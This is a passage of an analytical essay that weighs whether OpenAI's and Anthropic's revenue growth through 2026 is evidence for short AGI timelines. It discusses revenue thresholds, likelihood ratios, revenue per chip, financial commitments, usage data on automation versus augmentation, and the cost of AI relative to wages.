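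Other forecasters have used much higher thresholds. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project took combined revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and projected it forward to $100 trillion, which is close to the size of the world economy. The projection reaches that level around the end of 2031. Hardly anyone would deny that AGI had arrived by then if revenue were that high, but the threshold probably lies well beyond the automation of remote work, since it would include the value of physical work and much else.

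At the other extreme, critics of the tenfold argument thought $100 billion was absurdly low as a sign of AGI. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota $330 billion, and neither is close to building AGI. The usual answer is that Walmart mostly collects money people would otherwise have spent in other shops, while AI companies sell something that barely existed a few years ago. That is a fair reason not to compare them directly, but it doesn't make $100 billion a sign of AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that level in 2026, when even the argument's narrower milestone had not clearly been reached.

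A threshold tied to one occupation would be easier to check. A comment under the AI Futures Project's first-quarter update suggests watching whether revenue from AI coding is about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. This measure fits the Automated Coder milestone much better than total revenue does, but it has the same problem with prices, because AI could do nearly all programming and still bring in less than programmers used to earn.

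The next table shows how the threshold affects the wait, in years from August 2026.

| Threshold | Constant fivefold growth | Constant threefold growth | Fivefold at first, losing 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| $6 trillion | 2.5 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| $20 trillion | 3.3 | 4.8 | 17 |
| $100 trillion | 4.3 | 6.2 | 40 |

If revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, raising the threshold by a factor of 100 delays the date by less than three years. This is why the tenfold argument could give a two-year window even with such a vague threshold. With the slowdown, the same change moves the date from 2029 to 2066.

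So the threshold matters most to people who expect growth to slow. Someone might accept Erdil's slowdown, starting from threefold growth, but think AI will be cheap enough for $6 trillion to be the right threshold. They would expect the milestone in about 12 years instead of 25, which isn't a long timeline.

### Whether the argument is circular

Critics have also accused the tenfold argument of assuming its own conclusion. One compared it to arguing that a puppy must be a mutant because it has doubled in size over the past few weeks. If that growth continued, the puppy would outgrow Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books, and only a mutant puppy could get that big.

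Suppose no company can earn $10 trillion a year without AGI. Then a company can earn that much by the end of 2028 only if AGI exists by then, so the revenue can't be more probable than AGI. Someone who gives AGI by 2028 a 10% chance must give the revenue at most a 10% chance. A chart that projects $10 trillion in 2028 won't change their mind, because they already expect growth to slow before revenue gets that high.

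The sandwich-chain argument makes a similar point. According to the reply that introduced it, a chain with $4.2 billion in sales, growing 15% a year, would outgrow the world economy within 40 years. At that rate it would actually take about 73 years. The comparison is therefore weaker than it looks, because it extends three years of sandwich sales by 73 years, which is clearly unreasonable, while the tenfold argument extends three years of growth by another three.

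Defenders of the argument also point out that we know puppies stop growing because every previous puppy has. AI has no such record, and in principle it could do nearly all paid work, so there is no obvious limit on its revenue well below the size of the economy. The critic who made the puppy comparison accepted this. It is a good reason to think that revenue of $10 trillion is possible, but it doesn't show when AI would reach it, because an industry with room to grow that large could still take 50 years to get there.

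The argument for projecting the revenue trend is better without the word AGI. Its claim is then that if spending on AI keeps growing at the present rate, AI will be doing a large part of the world's paid work within a few years. On this reading, revenue growth measures how fast AI is becoming useful, and AGI is a name for a late stage of the same process, because an AI that does more and more kinds of paid work is getting closer to doing all of them.

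This reply answers the charge of circularity as long as the revenue comes from AI becoming more capable, but it is weaker to the extent that the revenue comes from customers discovering what existing models can do. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's update objects that a developer can sell more use of its models without getting much closer to AI that works without human programmers.

Part of the objection holds regardless. A forecaster who has already updated on past revenue growth shouldn't update again on a projection of that growth to 2028, because nobody has observed 2028 revenue.

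### Fast revenue instead of large revenue

The debate over the tenfold argument also led to a better version of it. One objector argued that AI revenue could reach $10 trillion a year without AGI. The world probably already spends about that much on engineering, medical advice, legal work and similar services. AI slightly better than today's might earn as much after another decade of spreading through the economy, even if it still couldn't do many other jobs.

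A defender of the argument agreed and narrowed the claim to revenue of $10 trillion *by 2029*. Slightly better versions of today's AI couldn't earn that much that soon, because companies would first have to build products around them, reorganise industries and drive out slower competitors. AI that could step straight into any professional's job wouldn't have to wait for these changes.

The revised argument treats the speed of revenue growth as the sign of AGI. If their revenue grew fivefold a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pass $1 trillion a year in early 2028 and $3 trillion that autumn. One participant thought that revenue in this range, if still growing fast, would be fairly strong evidence of AGI or something close to it, because adoption lags behind capability, so the AI of that time would be worth far more than it was earning. Reaching $3 trillion in 2036 instead would require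 growth of only 40% a year, which the steady spread of useful tools could explain.

This argument for short timelines relies on the main premise of the slow-diffusion view, that ordinary technology takes a long time to spread. If companies can instead adopt new tools very quickly, fast revenue growth doesn't require AI that replaces people. The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt the premise, since revenue growth accelerated without faster progress on the ECI, so at least some customers were able to adopt existing abilities quickly. But many of them were buying coding tools, which programmers can start using without their company having to reorganise, and adoption in hospitals or law firms could well be slower.

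The revised argument seems to be the best one from revenue to AGI, but it doesn't yet support a date because revenue in 2026 was far below the level at which it would apply. Forecasters can watch whether revenue reaches that level in 2027 and 2028, and someone with long timelines could agree to the argument in advance.

### Three methods that agree

The AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on revenue, coding uplift and time horizons. Kokotajlo was struck that they "gave basically the same answer, independently". He says he guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would lead to.

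The three methods may not be independent, because the same person chose the inputs for all of them after years of thinking about when such an AI would arrive. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but may still have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. One of them, Eli Lifland, saw the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

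The three methods also share most of their calculations. Each estimates how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder requires, and the same model then projects when developers will have that much. If the model overestimates how fast effective compute grows, all three dates will be too early. The revenue method is even less independent because it fits revenue to capability, then projects future sales from the same progress that drives the other two methods rather than from a separate sales trend.

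Fast growth also narrows the gap between the dates that different thresholds imply. In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo assumes that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If he had guessed 40-fold, it would have taken about 26 months.

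Much the same is true of revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the full uplift method gave a median of October 2027, according to figures from the project's website that a reader quotes in the comments. Anthropic's revenue, growing fivefold to sevenfold a year from $65 billion in July 2026, would give the same month if the threshold were roughly $450 billion to $680 billion. At sixfold growth, a threshold five times as high would delay the date by only eleven months. Very different guesses about revenue would therefore still have given a date within about a year of the other methods.

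The forecasts differ more between forecasters than between methods, which suggests that the result depends more on who chooses the inputs than on which trend they extend. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland in making the August forecasts, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model and lowered it to 60% because 70% felt too confident. Kokotajlo's median was more than two years before January 2030.

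Kokotajlo's exercise was still worth doing. If his guesses about revenue had implied 2040 while his guesses about coding speed implied 2027, he would have known that some of his beliefs were wrong. The agreement shows that one forecaster's beliefs about revenue, coding speed and task length are consistent with each other. The project could test whether the methods support each other by having a different person choose the inputs for each one, without seeing the others' choices.

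## Whether growth continues at larger scale

Forecasters should learn more from growth over the next few years than they did from past growth, because the two views differ more on what happens to large companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic together earned a few billion dollars a year, almost everyone could expect fast growth. At $105 billion a year, someone with long timelines should expect the companies to start running out of tasks that suit today's kind of AI. Someone with short timelines should expect AI to take on new kinds of work quickly enough to keep growth near its present pace.

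Burnham roughly estimates that AI that merely helps people work could bring in $220 billion a year. Revenue expectations under short and long timelines start to differ at around that level. The figure isn't a firm ceiling, but the further revenue rises above it, the harder it is to explain by useful tools alone.

### How other companies grew

Burnham's article for Epoch AI lists seven US companies that grew from about $10 billion in annual revenue to $100 billion within a decade. The only comparable company he found outside the US was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

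| Company | Years from about $10B to $100B | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5 | 1.6-fold |
| Tesla, Meta | 7 | 1.4-fold |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 | 1.3-fold |
| Walmart | 9 | 1.3-fold |
| Google | 10 | 1.3-fold |

Burnham had no complete database and relied on AI models and spot checks to find these companies, so he may have missed some. But the companies he found already grew unusually fast, and typical companies grow more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing much faster than any company he found. Combined, the two had revenue of about $18 billion in 2025 and should have close to $90 billion in 2026.

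The averages hide some short surges. Nearly all of Nvidia's growth came in two years, when its revenue slightly more than doubled each year from a base of about $28 billion. Gilead Sciences' revenue rose from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy's rose from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices jumped. Both companies' revenue levelled off and fell over the next two years. During the pandemic, Moderna's run rate rose 2.5-fold in one quarter from about $7 billion, and Zoom's briefly doubled every quarter from just over $1 billion, but growth soon collapsed at both companies.

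Most of these surges depended on a single product or an outside shock. AI companies have had no pandemic to lift their sales, and they have kept releasing better products. Nvidia's surge is the exception, but it came from AI, so it isn't a separate precedent.

The internet industry is a better comparison because it also sold a general-purpose technology. Erdil used its slowdown as a precedent for AI, but the industry grew very large before it slowed. Its worldwide revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000 and is still below $10 trillion. AI revenue could double three more times from its August 2026 level before reaching the size at which internet revenue slowed, and the internet reached that size without replacing most human work. However, internet revenue never grew fivefold a year at anything like AI's current size.

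### One surge or several waves

Sales of a new product often follow an *S-curve*, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off once most of the likely customers have bought it. You and Bye suggest two explanations for the growth in 2026. Coding agents may have produced one unusually steep curve, in which case growth would slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and eventually to the 20% to 30% typical of mature technology companies. Or each major step in AI capability may start a new curve before the last one flattens, so that total revenue keeps growing quickly.

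The readings imply different growth patterns over the next four quarters. The two companies' combined revenue grew 48% in the third quarter of 2026. If coding agents caused a single surge, growth should slow every quarter. For example, if the growth rate fell by a third each quarter, it would be 32%, 21%, 14% and 9%, and revenue would double over the year.

If new capabilities keep starting new waves, growth should be uneven and recover after slow quarters. For example, quarterly growth of 25%, 60%, 30% and 55% would quadruple revenue. The first quarter here is weaker than the first quarter of the single surge, so one disappointing quarter isn't enough to distinguish the readings. A strong recovery after a slow quarter would be better evidence of new waves.

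OpenAI's sales in the second half of 2026 moved with its releases. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the first half of the year difficult. He said annualised revenue rose 70% in the third quarter, and credited the model GPT-5.6 Sol and the agent ChatGPT Work, both released in July. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that sales surged again after GPT-6 came out in September. GPT-6.2 then had a lukewarm reception, and annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook.

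Anthropic's growth was uneven too. Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September. It was reported as $65 billion at the end of July, so it grew about 9% over August and September combined, then 14% in October. The October figure may exaggerate the recovery. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the latest 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscriptions, so one busy month can raise it a lot.

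These ups and downs fit successive waves somewhat better than a single surge. They also suggest that diffusion alone may raise revenue less than You and Bye expected. Businesses had surely not found every use for GPT-6 by October, yet their total spending with OpenAI stopped growing. However, some of that spending may have moved to Anthropic, which added $10 billion to its run rate in the first of those two months, so OpenAI's revenue alone can't show whether a wave had ended.

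Several more waves of revenue growth wouldn't necessarily mean short timelines. You and Bye suggest that the next ones might come from AI that can take on large projects or do white-collar work outside programming, but nobody knows how many such steps remain. Someone could expect two more waves and still think that full automation of remote work is decades away. A single wave is also possible if timelines are short, especially if developers keep their best AI for their own research.

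### What the year to August 2027 could show

The following calculation illustrates how much we could learn from one more year of revenue growth. It starts from the combined run rate of $105 billion in August 2026 and uses the same lognormal method as before. Suppose the median growth factor for the year is 4 if timelines are short and 2 if they are long, with σ at 0.6 for both. The table again assumes a forecaster who starts with a 30% probability of short timelines.

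| Run rate in August 2027 | Growth | Likelihood ratio | Probability of short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $158B | 1.5-fold | 0.3 | 11% |
| $210B | 2-fold | 0.5 | 18% |
| $315B | 3-fold | 1.1 | 32% |
| $420B | 4-fold | 1.9 | 46% |
| $630B | 6-fold | 4.3 | 65% |

Doubling the observed growth factor multiplies the ratio by 3.8, compared with only about 2.1 in the calculation for past growth, which used medians of 5 and 3 and a σ of 0.7. Growth is stronger evidence here because the medians are further apart and each view's prediction is slightly more precise.

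Another tripling of revenue would still be weak evidence about timelines, because it is only just above the break-even point of 2.8-fold. If revenue kept tripling, You and Bye note, it would naively match the size of the world economy in about six years, so a tripling by August 2027 would be "one down, five left to go". Almost all of the evidence would come from the later triplings, which are much harder to explain if timelines are long.

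Suppose revenue triples three years in a row, reaching $2.8 trillion in August 2029. The median annual growth expected under short timelines stays at 4x, while the median under long timelines falls from 2x to 1.6x and then to 1.3x, the median growth rate of Burnham's seven companies. The yearly likelihood ratios favoring short timelines are then 1.1, 1.5 and 2.4, which multiply to 4.1 and raise the forecaster's probability of short timelines from 30% to 64%. But if one mistaken assumption about demand caused the surprise in all three years, they count as roughly one observation, and the combined ratio is only about 1.5.

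Slow growth would settle the question sooner. With the same medians, two years of 1.5-fold growth would lower the forecaster's probability of short timelines from 30% to about 3%. This probably overstates the drop, since revenue is harder to predict if timelines are short. Setting σ to 1.0 for short timelines raises the likelihood ratio for the first slow year from 0.3 to 0.4, so the probability after that year would be 15% instead of 11%.

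The long-timelines median of 2 may also be too low. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies suggest that growth rates fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If AI revenue followed that pattern, starting from fivefold annual growth, it would still grow between 2.6-fold and 3.1-fold in the year to August 2027. Someone who considers this pattern normal might set the long-timelines median at 2.8. A tripling would then count very slightly against short timelines, and even sixfold growth would have a ratio of only 1.8.

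At the end of October, the two companies' run rates totaled about $131 billion. This implies annual growth of 2.4-fold to 2.9-fold since August, depending on whether one corrects the August figure for OpenAI's cloud sales. So far, growth for the year is almost exactly at the break-even point.

### More computing power or more revenue per chip

An AI company's revenue growth equals the growth in its computing power multiplied by the growth in its revenue per unit of computing power. One forecaster in the debate about Anthropic's tenfold revenue growth expected the company's computing power to roughly triple in 2027 and again in 2028. On that forecast, revenue could grow tenfold in either year only if revenue per unit of computing power more than tripled.

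Revenue growth in the illustration above can also be split into growth in computing power and growth in revenue per unit of computing power. If computing power triples by August 2027, revenue can more than triple only if revenue per unit also rises. Revenue per unit would have to rise by a third for revenue to quadruple, and would fall by a third if revenue only doubled.

In April 2025, Erdil estimated that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip. That is close to world output per person, which he took as a sign that AI was not far more productive than a typical worker. The figure had hardly changed since the launch of ChatGPT, although models had become much better, so all the revenue growth came from adding chips. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise before AI automated the whole economy and thought the figure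 might even fall by 2030.

Revenue per chip appears to have risen. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026. If the supply of chips tripled every year, it grew nearly sixfold over the same period, so revenue per chip rose almost threefold, to perhaps $28,000 a year. This estimate is rough because the two companies may also have used a growing share of the world's chips.

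Anthropic's accounts show the change more directly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the company's own measure of efficiency, revenue divided by the cost of computing. The table's figures for the other quarters are derived from the nine-month rise in costs that Financial Express reports.

| Quarter | Revenue | Computing costs | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
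| Q4 2025 | $2.05B | $3.0B | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73B | $3.4B | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56B | $5.6B | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96B | $9.8B | $1.73 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 5.6-fold while its computing costs less than doubled. So about two thirds of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from earning more per dollar of computing. Anthropic can't easily repeat that gain. In late 2025 it was spending more on computing than it earned, and part of the gain may have come from using a larger share of its capacity to serve customers. In the third quarter, revenue per dollar of computing fell by about 17%.

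The price of using a chip can change, though. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) attributes the company's third-quarter operating loss partly to more expensive short-term computing. If the average price Anthropic paid per chip rose by 20% (an invented figure), its revenue per chip stayed the same in the third quarter. If rents on existing chips kept rising while supply tripled, developers would evidently expect each chip to earn more. Falling rents would suggest that supply had caught up with demand.

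Profit margins can help too, since a company's margin should fall if its revenue grows quickly only because it sells computing near cost. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44% for the second quarter, before the company published its accounts. It judged that Anthropic's valuation at the time required 40% to 50%. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which also deducts research and other running costs, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, so growth had become more expensive, but the company still earned a surplus by that measure.

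The price of a given quality of AI has fallen steeply. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, in Hürriyet Daily News, cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, and OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80% in July. Revenue still grew because customers used much more AI and many moved to better, more expensive models.

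Vercel is a platform that lets software developers choose among AI models. In August, *open models*, which anyone can download and run, processed more than half of the text there, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money. People seem willing to pay a lot more for the best model on some tasks while using cheap ones for the rest.

Revenue growth would be stronger evidence for short timelines if it came from higher revenue per chip rather than from more chips, since that would suggest each hour of AI work is becoming more valuable. Falling revenue per chip is harder to interpret, because it could mean that customers have run out of valuable uses or that competition between equally capable models has pushed prices down.

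### Revenue pays for further progress

Revenue is both evidence about AI progress and one of its causes. It pays for computing power and attracts investment to buy more. Developers use that computing power to train better models, which bring in more revenue. A bad year for AI revenue could therefore delay the milestone.

Suppose the milestone has a 35% chance of arriving by 2031 if developers stay well funded and a 20% chance if they lose that funding (these figures are invented). With a 90% chance of continued funding, the overall probability is 33.5%. If weak sales lower the chance of continued funding to 50%, the overall probability falls to 27.5%, even if weak sales are not evidence about the technology itself. A forecaster who already included this effect when estimating how likely weak sales were under each view would count it twice by subtracting it again.

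Long contracts make weak sales more dangerous. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has about $901 billion in spending commitments. Roughly $452 billion is due before the end of 2030, including about $71 billion in the year starting in October 2026, which is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion in seven major computing contracts that Tully describes.

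Still, Anthropic could meet its commitments even if revenue stopped growing fivefold a year. If computing costs stay at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, growth of around 40% to 50% a year would cover the payments due by 2030. Anthropic also had $132 billion in cash and investments before it sold shares, and the sale raised $81 billion, according to Hindustan Times. It could survive a weak year, but several would probably force it to buy less computing than its rivals.

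OpenAI has less room for slower growth. It has committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade and had over $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion. Its run rate would have to grow nearly fourfold during 2027 for the year's revenue to reach that total. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would use up about $75 billion that year instead of $40 billion.

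Investors are already reacting to slower sales. Hindustan Times reports that they have become more concerned about OpenAI's finances, and that the company cut the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking. In 2025 Burnham warned that OpenAI would probably have to scale back its data centres if it missed its revenue targets, and that this could also hurt the companies that had bet on it. A shortfall could therefore slow AI research at several companies at once.

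### Bouchard's bets

In the debate under Schubert's essay, Bouchard offered to bet against anyone who thought it reasonable to extrapolate Anthropic's growth, which had averaged about 6.7-fold a year over three years. One bet was that Anthropic's run rate would not reach $125 billion by the end of 2026, and another was that it would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. The second bet was for a nominal sum, such as $20, to go to a charity of the winner's choice.

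Bouchard is very likely right about 2026. Anthropic was at $81 billion at the end of October and would have to grow 54% in two months, or about 24% a month, for Bouchard to be wrong. At October's pace, it would end the year at about $105 billion.

The 2027 bet is closer. Reaching $200 billion requires growth of just under 14% a month for seven months, almost exactly Anthropic's growth rate in October. At its average pace in August and September, it would reach only about $110 billion. Since Anthropic warns that growth will slow, Bouchard seems the favourite, but not by a wide margin if October began another period of rapid growth.

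Someone in the same discussion also offered a bet on Anthropic's recognised revenue in the first or second quarter of 2027, which extrapolation would put at $70 billion to $80 billion. To reach that, quarterly revenue would have to more than quadruple from its third-quarter level within three quarters, so this bet looks safer for the sceptic than the one on June's run rate.

These bets test whether a particular growth rate will continue, and missing their targets would be only weak evidence against short timelines. If Anthropic ended 2026 with a run rate of $105 billion, it would miss Bouchard's $125 billion mark despite having grown almost twelvefold in a year. Reaching $200 billion in June 2027 would also be only weak evidence for short timelines. If Anthropic kept up that pace until mid-August and OpenAI was then earning $60 billion a year, their combined run rate would be about $336 billion,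 or 3.2 times the August 2026 figure. If the median growth multiple is 4 under short timelines and 2 under long ones, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3.

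## Whether the money pays for replaced work

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI. If they use it to help employees who still do the work, and AI companies capture 10% of the value, as Burnham assumed, the AI creates $1 trillion of value a year and nobody has to lose a job. If they buy AI instead of employing people, the amount of work it replaces depends on its price relative to wages. If AI costs half as much as the workers, $100 billion replaces work that paid $200 billion, which is 1% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimated for the world's remote work. If it costs 3% as much, the same spending replaces work that paid $3.3 trillion, about a sixth of the total.

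*Automation-heavy revenue* comes from work that customers hand over entirely to AI, rather than from AI that helps a person do the work. Under short timelines, it should soon make up a large part of AI revenue, because the milestone is the point at which customers can hand over nearly all their computer work. Under long timelines, most revenue should keep coming from helping people work and from replacing a few narrow kinds of work. AI companies don't report the split, so forecasters have to infer it from how people use AI, which occupations they use it for, what it costs compared with wages, and what happens to customers' payrolls, output and profits.

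### How often people hand over a whole task

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closest to measuring whether AI revenue pays for replaced work. Anthropic has Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, 2026, *Economic primitives*). The Index sorts conversations into five patterns, and two count as *automation*. In a *directive* conversation, the user gives an instruction, such as to translate a document, and takes the result. In a *feedback loop*, the user also asks for changes, such as a more casual tone. In the other three patterns, which count as *augmentation*, the user develops the work with Claude, learns from it, or has it check something.

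If timelines are short, the automation share should rise for both long and quick tasks. If timelines are long, it could stay flat for years while people give AI small jobs and do the large ones themselves.

The automation share has so far been flat or falling. Anthropic's September 2025 edition put it at about 50% in the chat product, Claude.ai, and 77% among businesses using the *API*, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* gives a chat figure of 45% for November, and the newsletter The Business Engineer gives 44% for what appears to be February 2026. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that automation in the API fell sharply between the November and February samples. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled at about the same time, which fits a surge in help for workers a little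 better than a surge in replacement.

It fits only a little better because the share is a crude measure. It counts conversations rather than dollars or hours, so a ten-second translation counts as much as an agent's overnight rewrite of a billing system. It also moves when the mix of work changes. *Learning curves* describes coding tasks moving from the chat product to the API. Suppose, with invented figures, that people hand over 75 of 100 tasks in the API and 6 of 20 coding tasks in the chat product. If those 20 tasks move to the API and people then hand over 12 of them, the API's share falls from 75% to 72.5%, even though the total number of tasks handed over rises from 81 to 87.

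Experience may also lower the automation share. People who signed up for Claude at least six months ago are much less likely than newer users to give it a bare instruction, and more likely to work through several versions with it. Their conversations also succeed more often, even on the same kinds of task. A falling automation share could therefore mean that customers are learning to get more out of AI.

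Journalists have misread the figure as well. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three quarters of companies delegate full tasks to Claude. The 77% was a share of uses, and a few companies whose automated systems use Claude heavily could account for much of it.

The newest edition, from June 2026, gives no overall automation share in its main text, but it does rate how much users leave to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, score 0.37 points higher on average than chats and sessions in Cowork, its agent for other office work. About two thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more of the same task to Claude Code. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session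 that produces a blog post has one human prompt.

Claude Code users also choose the most capable models far more often, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among sessions that all use Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, the gap is still 0.26 points. The choice of product seems to matter more than the choice of model, so delegation could increase quickly as people switch from chatbots to agents, even if the models stopped improving. A large rise of that kind would be compatible with long timelines.

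*An Introduction to Agent Engineering* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises an Anthropic study of about 400,000 agent sessions, in which people made about 70% of the planning decisions and AI made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. An employer couldn't get the same result from most of those sessions without the person.

Revenue from customers who pay by usage isn't necessarily automation-heavy. Usage bills depend on *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and people who stay involved use a lot of them. In the June data, a typical work conversation about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as one from the lowest-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Together these factors explain nearly all of the difference (1.34 × 1.53 ≈ 2.05). On a logarithmic scale,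 more than half of it comes from the extra turns, which take more effort from the person.

Bills are still some evidence of how much work customers delegate, because users tend to delegate more for the kinds of output that consume more tokens, such as apps and websites (the correlation is 0.68). But a customer's bill could triple because the customer handed over three times as much work, or because its employees went back and forth with Claude for three times as long.

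### How far spending reaches beyond software

AI can't reach the milestone by replacing programmers alone. As the milestone approaches, spending on AI should spread across law, finance, marketing and administration, roughly in proportion to what employers pay people in those fields. If the milestone is far off, spending could stay concentrated in programming, where computers can check much of the output.

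No developer publishes its revenue by occupation. The nearest substitute is usage data from Anthropic, which matches conversations to O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks in about 800 US occupations. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, although those occupations account for only 4% of US jobs.

Chats have become more varied. Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai conversations to 19% between November and February. But personal use rose from 35% to 42% over the same period, and much of the variety came from people asking about topics such as sports and home maintenance. The share of occupations in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed at about 49%.

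Use of Anthropic's API, which brings in most of its revenue, became more concentrated while its chats came to cover a wider range of tasks. The API's ten most common tasks grew from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026, and the share of computing tasks rose by 14%. Anthropic's revenue therefore probably came to depend on a narrower range of tasks over those months.

API use showed some signs of spreading, with two groups of workflows at least doubling their share in three months. In one, businesses use Claude to research potential customers and draft sales emails, and in the other, to monitor financial markets and propose trades. Output per worker at Anthropic itself has risen unevenly. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that code submissions per engineer rose about 5.1-fold in five months, compared with 1.4-fold for invoices processed per accounts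 employee.

The API sample contains only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, while nearly half of the company's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, as Nolan notes. If banks and insurers buy mostly through those marketplaces, as seems plausible, the sample makes spending look narrower than it is.

Coding can also replace work that isn't coding. Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, is based on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. The interviewees described in detail 100 internal tools they had built with AI. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, 80 of these tools automated tasks that people once did by hand, and the other 20 replaced software the company had been buying. If a clerk builds a tool that sorts invoices, the Index may record a programming task even though the tool replaces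 clerical work.

Revenue from AI coding can also be compared with the combined income of all software engineers, a marker that one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters tentatively suggested in reply to a reader of the first-quarter update. Claude Code alone was earning more than $2.5 billion a year in early February 2026, nine months after its release. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 25 million software engineers earning $40,000 on average, or $1 trillion together, and that half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $131 billion in October came from coding. Coding revenue would then be about 6.5% of engineers' pay, and at fivefold growth a year it would match that pay in about 20 months.

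Passing that mark wouldn't show that AI had replaced the engineers, because cheap coding leads people to commission software they would never have hired an engineer to write.

### What AI costs compared with wages

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, compared the cost of running frontier models with the cost of human labour on METR's software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR timed people with relevant expertise on these tasks. On tasks long enough that the models succeed only half the time, Redwood Research found that running a model costs roughly 3% as much as paying a person, and that this percentage hasn't risen as the models have improved.

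Short timelines roughly require AI to cost less than the workers it would replace. If AI could do most remote work but cost more, employers would keep the workers. Long timelines are compatible with a low price for AI, as long as the obstacle is what AI can do.

The bill for a single AI task has risen steeply. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the effect of larger tasks from that of using more compute on the same task. Only the second makes AI more expensive relative to human labor, so the rise doesn't by itself support some people's conclusion that AI is pricing itself out of the market. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour. If a model's bill rises from $3 to $30 because it now completes ten-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks, the model still costs 3% as much as the engineer. If the bill rises to $30 for the same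 one-hour task, the model costs 30% as much.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the cost of running AI may grow faster than the length of the tasks it can complete. The trend in METR's time horizons would then be misleading, he points out, because part of the progress would come from rising spending on computing. In an invented example, if task length triples every year and the cost per task grows fivefold, AI's cost relative to a human's rises by two thirds a year. Starting from 3% of human cost, AI would take about seven years to reach 100%. So even if Ord is right that AI's relative cost is rising, it need not stop AI from replacing human work before a short-timelines date.

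METR has proposed a measure called the *expenditure horizon* that would help settle this. The Decoder describes it as the budget at which AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. AI is better value than the person only below that budget. A fast-rising expenditure horizon would be better evidence for short timelines than a low price on tasks of fixed length, because it would show AI becoming cost-competitive with people on larger projects.

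At 3% of engineers' wages, the $65 billion of coding revenue in the earlier illustration would buy about $2.2 trillion of engineering work, more than twice what the engineers earn. Engineers still have jobs, so most of the money can't be replacing their work at anything like that price.

Failed attempts explain part of the difference. Wiblin gives METR's rule of thumb for tasks on which a model succeeds half the time: it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Consider three ten-hour tasks, one of each kind, that would cost $1,000 each if an engineer did them. Suppose each attempt by the AI costs $30, checking it takes an engineer an hour, and after two failures the engineer does the job:

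- The task the AI always completes costs $130.
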